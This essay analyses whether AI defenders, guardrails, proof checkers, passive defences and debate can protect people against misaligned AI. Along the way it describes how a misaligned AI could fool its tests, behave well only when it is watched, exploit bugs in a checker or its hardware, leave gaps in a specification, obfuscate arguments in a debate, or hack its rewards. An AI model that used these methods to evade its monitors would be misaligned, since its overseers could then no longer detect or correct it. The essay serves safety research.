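By contrast, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks humanity has a better than 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and nobody has a surprising new insight. His reason is that the alignment problem might be easy, or might not arise at all, for systems of roughly human ability, though he thinks it could also be extremely hard.

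Training on huge amounts of human writing could give a system a good grasp of ordinary ideas such as "do what the supervisor is hoping for". A modest amount of further training might then make it act on that idea. It could also learn to fool the supervisor, but a system only about as clever as a person would find this hard under even basic audits, so training might not favour deception. Developers could add simple countermeasures, such as training some AIs to make the best case they can that other AIs are dangerous and having people check a random sample of these accusations in depth.

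If this works and takes little extra work, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones of similar ability. They could do a great deal of alignment research, monitor other systems and repair security holes. Karnofsky thinks any of several results might be decisive: an alignment method that takes little extra work and holds for more capable systems, a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or software so secure that people can contain even very capable AIs. Success would tend to reinforce itself, because the aligned majority could help suppress misaligned systems.

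This avoids circularity because it assumes alignment only for systems that are comparatively easy to supervise. It also answers the worry about nine attackers for every defender by reversing the ratio. But some of the evidence behind it is out of date. Karnofsky found the models of the time relatively reassuring because developers trained them mostly to predict text, with very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has, because developers now rely much more on rewarding the outcomes of long tasks. The hacking of a grading system by OpenAI models is an example of the mistaken rewards he worried about.

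Nate Soares doubts the first step. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky's summary of their late-2022 exchange, records Soares's view that there are deep reasons why training an AI to do important scientific research, including alignment research, would be dangerous by default. If he is right, a human-level system could be easy to align only while it is of little use for the research Karnofsky wants from it. Karnofsky disagrees, but could imagine being about 70 per cent confident in Soares's view if he had thought about it much more.

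Karnofsky also considers the objections that AI might pass through the human level too quickly for anyone to use aligned human-level systems, and that attack might be so much easier than defence that a small misaligned minority could cause widespread destruction. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* supports the second worry, because defenders have to secure many weak points while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Karnofsky's reply to that worry is that history shows little sign that small groups can cause destruction on that scale, though no historical group had the abilities in question.

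He finds each of the three objections plausible but less than 50 per cent likely. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be 12.5 per cent. His estimate of more than 10 per cent is therefore compatible with taking the pessimists quite seriously, and is far weaker than a claim that things will probably be fine.

### Finding the aligned system

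The calculations so far assume that a world is better if it contains at least one aligned system, but people also have to know which system that is. If each of ten independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is. But if people can't tell which systems are aligned and pick one at random to defend them, the chance that they pick an aligned one is still 10 per cent, the same as if there were only one system.

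Passing a test can raise the probability that a system is aligned, by an amount that depends on how often misaligned systems also pass. Suppose 10 per cent of systems are aligned and all of them pass. If one misaligned system in twenty also passes, a system that has passed is aligned with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 per cent. If half of the misaligned systems pass, the probability is about 18 per cent. If every misaligned system behaves well during the test and so passes, it remains 10 per cent.

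This helps explain why Eli Lifland told Kokotajlo that whether people could work out how to evaluate alignment in 2028 seemed more important than whether they could make aligned human-level AGIs by then. He added that the two are correlated and that making such systems would help with evaluating them. A reliable test lets people choose the right defender, reject the others and change their training methods until a system passes. If none passes, they at least know not to hand over power. People without such a test might not dare to use an aligned system even if they already had one.

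The more often developers use an unreliable test, the more likely it is to pass at least one misaligned system. If they test twenty misaligned systems and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. This is most dangerous if the shared method does not work, because then every system that passes is misaligned.

Finnveden thinks that at some level of AI capability, people will probably be unable to settle arguments between AIs about which of them are misaligned, or about which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. The AIs would know relevant things that people couldn't check, and some arguments would be too complicated for anyone to find the flaw. Davidson was less sure. He thought people could get strong evidence they would understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the laboratory, or experiments showing that it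 knew an answer and withheld it. He granted that a careful AI might stick to plots too complicated for another AI to explain to humans, but thought this would leave it with fewer plots to choose from.

Competition might also make the choice easier. In the discussion of *Godzilla Strategies*, Carl Shulman argued that weaker, less informed parties routinely judge better when stronger ones compete for their approval. Customers learn more from rival companies than from a monopoly, and politicians treat voters better when they can lose elections. He added that using two different AIs does not mean having more AI in total, since the alternative is two copies of the same one. Wentworth replied that humans would have too little to offer. He expects that once AI reaches or somewhat passes human level, cheap copying will soon make people's support almost irrelevant to which AI wins. Shulman's examples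 support Wentworth on this point, because customers and voters have money and votes that the stronger parties need. Competition can help people identify a good defender only while they still control something the AIs need.

### Whether understanding does the work

Wentworth claimed that interpretability tools would provide nearly all of the safety, which would leave little for the defender to do. He thought such tools would raise a plan's chance of working from close to zero to close to 100 per cent, and that adding a defender might even make things worse by complicating the system.

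He distinguishes clever ways of controlling something people understand from those for controlling something they do not. If people knew what sends Godzilla into a frenzy, what puts him to sleep and how far tests on small lizards apply to him, they would have many ways to recover from a mistake. In the terms used above, understanding makes the test for alignment reliable, and without a reliable test even a world with an aligned system in it is not much safer.

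This is convincing as advice to a single developer that wants to keep its own system under control, but less so if the danger comes from someone else's system. Suppose a laboratory can read its own AI perfectly, while a laboratory in another country runs a misaligned AI that it has never inspected. The first laboratory can use its tools to confirm that its own AI is loyal, but the tools do not repair the world's software or put filters in its buildings. In the inequality, the defending AI supplies x, and the tools determine whether x counts for people or against them. The defending AI's contribution is therefore small only if people can inspect and correct every dangerous system.

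The tools also still have to be developed, and AI might help. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* calls it obvious that current techniques are unreliable, but does not claim to know what would happen if large numbers of AGIs worked on the problem. They might make unexpected breakthroughs, or examine a network's internal features one by one in far more detail than people could. Karnofsky also thinks interpretability is a promising area to automate.

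If understanding depends on AI labour, some of the circularity comes back, because people would need AI they can trust to build the tools, and would need the tools to know which AI to trust. Wentworth's answer depends on how they use the AI. If they train one opaque system to report on what another is thinking, they have no built-in way to notice when the reports are wrong. If AIs serve as research assistants and people check the results, he thinks the plan still has problems but is not a Godzilla strategy. People can check a proof or repeat an experiment without trusting the assistant that produced it, but they cannot do the same with its bare assurance that another system is loyal.

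## Defenders built for one narrow task

Some optimists answer the circularity objection by calling for AI defenders that only detect attacks, predict consequences or verify proofs. They argue that such a system needs to be correct but doesn't need to be loyal, just as a smoke alarm protects the people in a house as long as it sounds when there is smoke and stays quiet when there is none. People can likewise use a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

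The reply is somewhat persuasive, because people can test one kind of output more thoroughly than an AI's whole character. But a defender has to be correct in the rare cases that decide the outcome, such as the one engineered pathogen among thousands of ordinary samples. Even a defender with no goals of its own might fail in those cases, because the attacking AI has searched for inputs that fool the defender.

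### Whether specialists beat generalists

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wrote that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent machine "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He added that a defender might not need much intelligence at all, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent.

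Board games only partly support the claim that a specialized AI will always beat a general one at its task. A phone program that can only play chess beats every grandmaster. But in 2017 AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, beat Stockfish, a leading program that people had refined for chess alone. AlphaZero trained separately for each game, so it is only a partial counterexample. A more serious problem is that a general AI with access to a computer can run the chess program too, which removes the specialist's advantage.

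Chess also has fixed rules, whereas an attacker in the real world can switch methods when it is losing. If a specialised bug-finder has closed every hole in a company's software, the attacker can bribe an employee for the password. People also switched methods to defeat smallpox, one of LeCun's viruses. They vaccinated one another until it could no longer spread, without becoming better than it at infecting cells.

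LeCun's condition of similar resources leaves out the number of routes an attacker can choose from and the efficiency of each specialist, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the attacker has computing power A and can choose among m routes, such as hacking, biology and persuasion, and each specialist is s times as efficient in its own field as the attacker. Since the attacker may put all its computing power into one route, each specialist needs A/s, and covering all the routes takes mA/s. In the earlier inequality, k is then m/s. If specialists are ten times as efficient, the defenders need half the attacker's computing power to cover five routes and five times the attacker's to cover fifty. If the attacker finds a route nobody listed, no specialist will be defending it.

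The calculation is crude, since one improvement can close several routes of attack and attackers have to spend effort looking for new ones. But it suggests that LeCun's claim is reasonable for a well-defined contest and doubtful for the job he gave his machine, because neutralising a superintelligence involves many different tasks.

### Drexler's separate services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a version of the idea that does not depend on one specialist winning. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people could have superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent. They would instead use many AI services, each of which takes a limited task, works on it with limited time and resources, and returns a result. Examples of such tasks include translating a document, designing a circuit, and looking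 for errors in somebody else's design.

AI services can also develop new services. One system proposes a design, another trains it, another tests it, and people decide whether to use it. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any system that has self-improvement as a goal. Drexler claimed that people could get most of what general agents offer without building them, but he did not claim that nobody would build them.

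A country might defend itself with one AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, another that finds bugs in hospital software, and a third that looks for unusual patterns of illness. The DNA screener needs no information about the hospital. If its training has gone slightly wrong, it might pass some dangerous orders, but it has no plan for taking over the country and few means of carrying one out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recommends similar limits for specialised systems. Developers can restrict the information such a system has, the actions it can take, and how far ahead it can plan.

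Somebody still has to decide which services a country needs, divide the work among them and act on the results. While people do this, the arrangement resembles an ordinary government with very good tools. But if an attack moves too fast for people to coordinate the response, the government will want an AI to do it, and that AI will need a broad view of the world, long plans and the authority to give orders. It is then hard to distinguish from the general agent that the services were supposed to replace. Alignment also matters for the service that develops other services, since a fault in it could spread to all of them.

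Services that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Suppose one service picks promising research topics, another designs molecules and a third orders the ingredients. Each might do its own job well while together they produce a poison, because none of them checks what the molecule is for. An extra service could check this, but it would have to understand a great deal about chemistry, people and their intentions.

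### A predictor that blocks harmful actions

Bengio and colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that would be as intelligent as possible but have very few affordances (the actions open to a system) and very little goal-directedness. In an overview for LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to pursue the idea, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that agency rests on these three properties, each a matter of degree.

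The Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability, favouring short theories that predict well. A neural network, called the inference machine, then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and flattery. The Scientist AI should instead treat a text as evidence. From "this supplement cures colds" it learns that somebody wrote the sentence, which might be because the supplement works or because the writer sells it.

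Bengio and colleagues propose to use this system as a guardrail, which checks another AI's actions before they take effect. Suppose an AI agent in a laboratory wants to order some DNA fragments under the rule "do nothing that could seriously harm people":

1. The Scientist AI generates the plausible interpretations of the rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the order would violate at least one of them.
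3. If this probability is above a threshold that people have chosen, the guardrail blocks the order.

Nobody can write down exactly what counts as harm, so a careful guardrail checks each order against many interpretations of the rule. That way, a clever agent can't get an order through by finding one interpretation that allows it. But the system has to learn which interpretations are plausible, which is part of what alignment researchers have been trying to teach AI systems. Too few interpretations leave loopholes, while too many make the guardrail block ordinary medicine, because almost every treatment harms somebody under some interpretation.

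Setting the threshold is also difficult. If the guardrail approves N actions, each with a probability of at most t of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is at most Nt. A threshold of one in a million therefore allows up to one expected catastrophe per million approved actions. An agent that acts often needs a much stricter threshold than one that acts rarely, but nobody can learn from experience whether an estimate of one in a billion is accurate. The company that owns the agent also has a reason to raise the threshold, because it loses money each time the guardrail blocks a harmless action.

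### How a predictor might acquire goals

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways this could go wrong. A system that tried to maximise its long-run accuracy might give answers that make the world easier to predict. An election forecast can change the result, so there may be several forecasts that would each come true if the system announced it. A perfectly accurate predictor could then affect who wins by choosing which of these forecasts to announce.

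The proposal includes several precautions. The system trains on a fixed set of data, so its answers don't change what it learns from next. It keeps no memory between questions. People can also ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, which removes any benefit from influencing the reader. The proposal also describes a problem with this last precaution. If the imagined situation contradicts what the system knows, its probability is zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Any answer then fits the training objective equally well, which again leaves room for a hidden choice. The guardrail should therefore reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely.

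Hidden goals could also enter through the theories themselves. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be rare because a theory that contains a hidden goal has to be longer, and each extra bit of length halves its initial probability. Ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Such a theory would also tend to predict worse, since it uses some of its limited computation for scheming.

Both considerations help, but less than one would expect from the number. A good model of the world has to include deceptive people and AIs anyway, so a theory that uses one of them to choose some of the answers might not need many extra bits. If the theory gives a false answer only to one decisive future question, it also loses hardly any accuracy on past data. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

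The strongest mathematical claim for the Scientist AI is that its training objective has one best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the initial assumptions. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, so it would become safer as it became more capable. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers scale them up. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power. A real network never fully reaches the solution, and its remaining errors might be exactly where an attacker would look for them.

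### What LawZero has done since

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a paper called *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and described a property called consequence invariance. Training rewards the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens after it gives an answer. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. The paper argues that training does not push it toward such dishonesty, so the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is extremely small under stated conditions.

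This reply addresses the circularity objection more directly than most because it gives a reason why the defender would not share the attacker's fault. If the attacker became misaligned because its developers rewarded it for outcomes, a defender that never received such rewards lacks that cause of misalignment. The argument is weaker against ordinary error. The predictor could mistakenly approve an action without being misaligned, and one such mistake might be enough to let a dangerous agent act.

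LawZero also keeps the predictor separate from anything that acts. Code that people can audit handles any web searches or tool use the larger system needs, and a guardrail withholds answers that it rates as too risky. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the predictor, which is not a chatbot, to a network of theories that people can question. It notes that even a faithful copy of a human scientist would have human loyalties and a talent for manipulation.

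The complete system is still some way off. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool that companies could attach to their existing models, perhaps followed later by an entirely new model. The 2025 proposal also began with guardrails that developers adapt from ordinary language models, and it called these not perfectly reliable. These early guardrails are more exposed to the circularity objection than the final design because they were trained in much the same way as the systems they check.

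Money is now less of an obstacle. LawZero started with about 30 million dollars, and Canada and Germany have since promised it 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it needs to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. It may need a great deal more. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This is a much less comfortable position than LeCun's, and it leaves open whether any narrow system can meet the requirement.

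A guardrail also protects people only from AIs whose owners have attached it. If another country runs a misaligned AI without one, that AI can act without having its plans approved. The Scientist AI could still help against such an attacker by interpreting sensor data or proposing vaccines, but people or other machines would have to carry out the defense.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

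Even if LawZero succeeds and its predictor has no goals, the predictor's owners can still turn it into an agent with a simple loop. They ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, tell it what happened, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this procedure and treat it as misuse, which they hope to prevent with further guardrails, security and law.

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the classic argument that people will build agent AIs rather than keep to tool AIs, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI in his sense only gives information or advice, while an agent AI acts on it. He argues that agents have an economic advantage. A trading firm whose AI buys and sells by itself will beat one whose AI writes recommendations for a human to approve, because the human is slow and adds little. He also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent.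 An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time, so it learns faster than a system that takes whatever its owners provide.

Bengio and colleagues answer the argument about learning, at least for science. They would train a generator of experiments using simulated results. The generator proposes an experiment, the Scientist AI picks a theory that might be true, and the system works out what the experiment would show if that theory were correct. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how much each experiment would reduce the uncertainty between theories. People then carry out the most informative experiments. The system chooses its data intelligently without acting on the world or preferring any particular result.

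Speed matters more in a conflict than in a laboratory. If an attack on a power grid takes seconds, a defender that advises a human operator is too slow, and the grid's owners will let the defender disconnect power stations without asking. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They also suggest that a safe superintelligent agent might be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, and they list helping people to design it among the uses of the Scientist AI. If such an agent is necessary, alignment still has to be solved, and the Scientist AI is a tool for solving it.

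Branwen's argument does not show that every tool becomes an agent. Nobody has an economic reason to turn a proof checker into one, for example. The pressure to use agents is strongest for work that is broad, urgent and hard to specify in advance, and much of the defence against a superintelligence is work of this kind.

### Proofs from an untrusted system

Another approach allows the most capable system to be an agent, even a misaligned one, but accepts its work only with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, groups several research programmes of this kind under the name in its title. David Dalrymple credits a later proposal by Drexler for the idea of separating the people or systems that specify a task, solve it and check the solution.

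Every version has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's output affects its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the output meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least that the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

One example is translating old software from the programming language C into Rust, which prevents many common security holes. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model describes what inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. An AI then writes the new program and a proof that it meets the specification. If the proof is valid, the program meets the specification regardless of the AI's goals, its training,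 or whether anyone understands how the AI works.

Checking the proof does not take enormous intelligence, even though finding it may. Each step has to follow from earlier steps by one of a small number of rules, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a program to check this in a few hundred lines. Nobody has to understand the proof itself. The checker is the clearest case of a narrow defender that only needs to be correct, because it has no goals and is small enough for many people to read in full.

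The AI that looks for proofs could also be narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training it only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact with nothing except a theorem prover. It would then know little about people and have few opportunities to influence them.

### Attacking the checker

In the comments on Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Thane Ruthenis argued that even this would fail against a superintelligence. He was considering whether people could make a deal with a misaligned AI and ask it for tools to check that it was keeping its side. He thought the AI would sabotage any such tool, even one that came with a mathematical proof, by exploiting bugs in the proof checker or bugs in human minds that lead people to misunderstand what the tool does.

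His argument about bugs in the checker is too confident. A superintelligence would be very good at finding any bug that exists, but if the checker's few hundred lines of code are correct, no amount of intelligence will get an invalid proof past them. This is unusual in the dispute about AI defenders, where a more capable attacker normally has a better chance of success. Several teams could also write checkers independently, and a proof would be accepted only if it passed all of them.

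The machine that runs the checker is harder to secure. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row and make a correct program run incorrectly. One proposed remedy is to build up from simple sensors, memory devices and processors that come with their own proofs and reveal any tampering. Buterin also favours hardware that people can verify, and thinks AI-enabled automation would make it much easier to produce.

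Ruthenis's point about human minds is the stronger one. A valid proof shows that a statement is true, but people may misread the statement. Suppose an AI designs a medical implant and proves that the implant will never release any of 10,000 known poisons. A hurried official could take this to mean that the implant is safe. The AI could then cause harm without defeating the proof checker, by designing the implant to release a poison that isn't on the list.

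### Errors outside the proof

The implant is an example of a bad specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that good ones are hard to write. Specifying that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, is fairly easy. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. People can substitute something measurable for harm, but a powerful system that optimises for the measurement will tend to find cases where it doesn't match real harm.

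They do point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define precisely what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is clear enough. They also expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases in which two versions differ. But a misaligned AI doing this work can leave a gap in the specification and exploit it later, and people have to notice the gap without its help. Their plan to rewrite the world's old software with AI has the same problem, because the AI must infer from the existing code what its programmers intended.

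A proof also doesn't rule out errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. It therefore helps to approve an AI's plans for short periods and then check again, provided that people correct the model in between.

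Even these figures are optimistic if the planner is hostile. A model can be right about 999 ordinary plans in a thousand, but a misaligned AI trying to get a harmful plan past the verifier would search for the one it gets wrong. The limit ε has to hold for the worst plan the AI could find, which is a much stronger requirement than being accurate on average. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of research on the safety of such models, similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. Errors in what it observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

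Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They answer that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible, since the AI would need one too. This shows that such a model could exist, but not that people could understand it. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and understandable would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to list everything people might do, without predicting what they will do, and to require a plan to be safe in every case. This is much safer, but because almost any plan is dangerous if people respond badly enough, it would rule out many useful ones.

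Some researchers hope that AI systems can learn models that are easier to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a simplified symbolic version alongside it. A verifier could then reason about the symbolic version, and people could measure how far it departs from the learned model. This is still a research programme, not a working defence. That departure is also only one source of error, because the learned model could itself be wrong about the world.

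Proof checking therefore answers the circularity objection for tasks that people can state exactly, in settings they understand well. These include a lot of software and some hardware, which matters because many imagined attacks begin with hacking. For other tasks, people have to trust the specification and the world model, and the more of these an AI supplies, the more its alignment matters. When nobody can state a task formally, people need other ways to judge an AI's answers.

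### Defences that work without AI

The surest way to avoid trusting an AI defender is to use defences that contain no AI. Buterin wants defence to rely more on "armor the sheep" measures, such as air filters, and less on hunting down all the wolves. Hunting down attackers requires surveillance and somebody with the power to act on it. A powerful AI could take over that apparatus, or LeCun's AI police, and use it to attack people, but it could not use air filters to hunt them.

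Against airborne disease, Buterin proposes better ventilation, filters and lamps that kill airborne germs with ultraviolet (UVC) light. He estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests with immediate results by a further factor of 3, and even a simple boost to the airways' immune defences by another factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, near the top of his range of 10 to 20. He says a reduction of this size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles.

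These measures might barely stop measles. In a population without immunity, each case infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction brings that to one or slightly less, while a ten-fold reduction leaves it above one. The tests also depend on sensors and software, which an AI could disable. Without the tests, the reduction is only six-fold, and each measles case would still infect two or three people. Better air alone would have stopped the original strain of Covid, which had about three infections per case, but an AI designing a weapon would presumably aim for something worse. Buterin acknowledges that these measures do not cover tiny killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which might go unrecognised by immune systems), though he thinks the defence against them would be more symmetrical.

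Passive defences add to H, the term in the earlier inequality for the capability people have without AI. They keep working even if every AI defender turns against people. Software proven correct has some of the same advantage, because it can run without the AI that may have written it. Both still depend on honest builders, and Demski's warning that misaligned AIs could supply poor versions applies to filters too. But people can easily test a filter with a particle counter and install it years before any attack.

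Kokotajlo said this was perhaps the only one of Buterin's policy recommendations he disagreed with. He agrees that it is better to armour the sheep when there is a choice, but often there is none. A world in which violent crime was impossible would be better, but societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour. He would decide case by case, and for superintelligence he would still prioritise aligning the most powerful AIs.

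The murder example shows that passive defences are not enough. Buterin does not deny this and asks only that they make up a larger share of defence. Cities have both locks and police, and good locks leave the police less to do, though how much less depends on the threat. Filters, verified software and secure hardware would remove some of the quickest ways to kill people or seize control of their machines. Buterin offers nothing as simple against persuasion, where he still needs somebody who can build the loyal analyser.

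## Defenders weaker than the systems they check

Buterin's analyser may be slightly weaker than the persuader it watches. If that is acceptable, people could use an older, weaker system to check a newer one, rather than having to find a trustworthy system at the frontier, where Kokotajlo expects there to be none. For example, a hospital group might have a very capable new AI rewrite its ventilator software, and have last year's AI read every change before anyone installs it. This answers the circularity objection only if last year's AI is more trustworthy than the new one and can still catch the new one's mistakes and tricks.

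### Why a weaker system may deserve more trust

People have used the older system for longer, so more of its faults are known. Its developers have also had time to test it more fully. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes n randomly chosen tests without failing, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean tests, the developers can rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent at that confidence level, and after 30,000 they can rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

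Developers learn little from such tests if a system recognises them and behaves well only while being tested. But to fool its developers for a year, a system has to tell tests from real use, keep its story consistent and work out what the developers can see. A system too weak to keep track of a week-long project probably can't do this. Karnofsky is hopeful about systems of roughly human ability partly for the same reason.

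These reasons get weaker as AI improves. Last year's system is weak only compared with this year's, and it may still be able to deceive people. If a company replaces its leading model every few months, the older model's record is only a few months long. That record also consists mostly of ordinary work rather than encounters with a much more capable system that is trying to mislead it.

A misaligned checker also needs very little skill to do harm, because it only has to approve a change it should have reported. Developers can partly guard against this by planting known faults and counting how many the checker reports. They can do this much more easily with a checker than with the system that wrote the software, because they know the right answers in advance. But a high score shows only that the checker reports the kinds of faults people thought to plant.

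### Checking and producing

A weak system can catch a stronger one if checking work is easier than producing it. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a minute or two. The gap is most extreme for formal proofs. Computer scientists express this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

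*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the distinction to training AI. For the easiest tasks, people can show a system what to do. They can't perform harder tasks themselves, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, but they can recognise success. On still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for people to see.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important outputs are of this last kind. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that no AI could produce something both powerful enough to save the world and safe for people to use after checking it. Such a plan would be valuable because it relied on knowledge people lack, so they couldn't work out everything it would do. He argues that they could foresee all of its effects only if the AI were much weaker than humans in that field. They couldn't be that sure even of a plan from someone as clever as themselves who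 was trying to fool them.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the debate method, replied in 2022 that this doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. But that experience comes mostly from checking products whose designers wanted them to work, and a hostile designer's work is harder to check. Still, many defensive tasks require less than Yudkowsky asks for. Doctors can run a trial of a vaccine without foreseeing everything it does in the body, and engineers can run ventilator software on an artificial lung for months. How much a trial helps depends on whether the harm would show up under its conditions.

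People can also get help with checking. Scalable oversight covers methods by which a weaker judge, human or AI, can supervise a more capable system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), volunteers answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done by themselves. However, the assistant wasn't trying to make them fail.

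*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight methods are hard to verify on the tasks that require them, because people by definition struggle to evaluate those tasks. Researchers mostly work around this by testing the methods on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't.

### Debate

Debate tries to help a weak judge by having a second strong system look for flaws in the first one's answer. The procedure that Irving and his co-authors proposed is simple:

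1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training repeats this many times.

In the hospital example, the first system might claim that its new ventilator software never exceeds the safe pressure. The second answers that it can if a sensor fails. The first replies that a backup routine takes over in that case, and the second objects that the routine doesn't start after a power cut. The judge now only has to check whether it does, without understanding the rest of the software.

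The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Neither system has to be trustworthy beforehand, but the two do have to compete, because collusion would remove their reason to be honest.

The mathematical case for debate replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. By itself, H can answer a question q only if the problem is in P. If one system may supply evidence x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true, which gives NP. If a second system may reply with y, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. Each extra round adds another "some" or "every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,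 however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP.

For example, suppose two AI systems debate how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Counting them one by one would mean checking about 10³⁰ numbers. Instead, the first system states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second system says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

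The theorem assumes optimal play. In the example, the second system has to know which half contains the error, which may require it to count the primes itself. Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power in the theorem and call the result an analogy. They also worry about human judges, who tend to accept arguments for things they already believe and might not understand a debate about unfamiliar mathematics.

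"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels for the classifier, and the liar had to commit in advance to one false answer, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't forge them, so it had a harder job than a system arguing in words.

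### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can win with an unconvincing lie by making the flaw in its argument impossible to locate. Suppose it claims that a number is prime when the number is the product of two huge primes. It divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The honest debater therefore can't say which range contains a factor, and loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments have also appeared unprompted in experiments.

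*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces forms of debate that an honest system can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the ventilator software, that would mean explaining every part of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible objection, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

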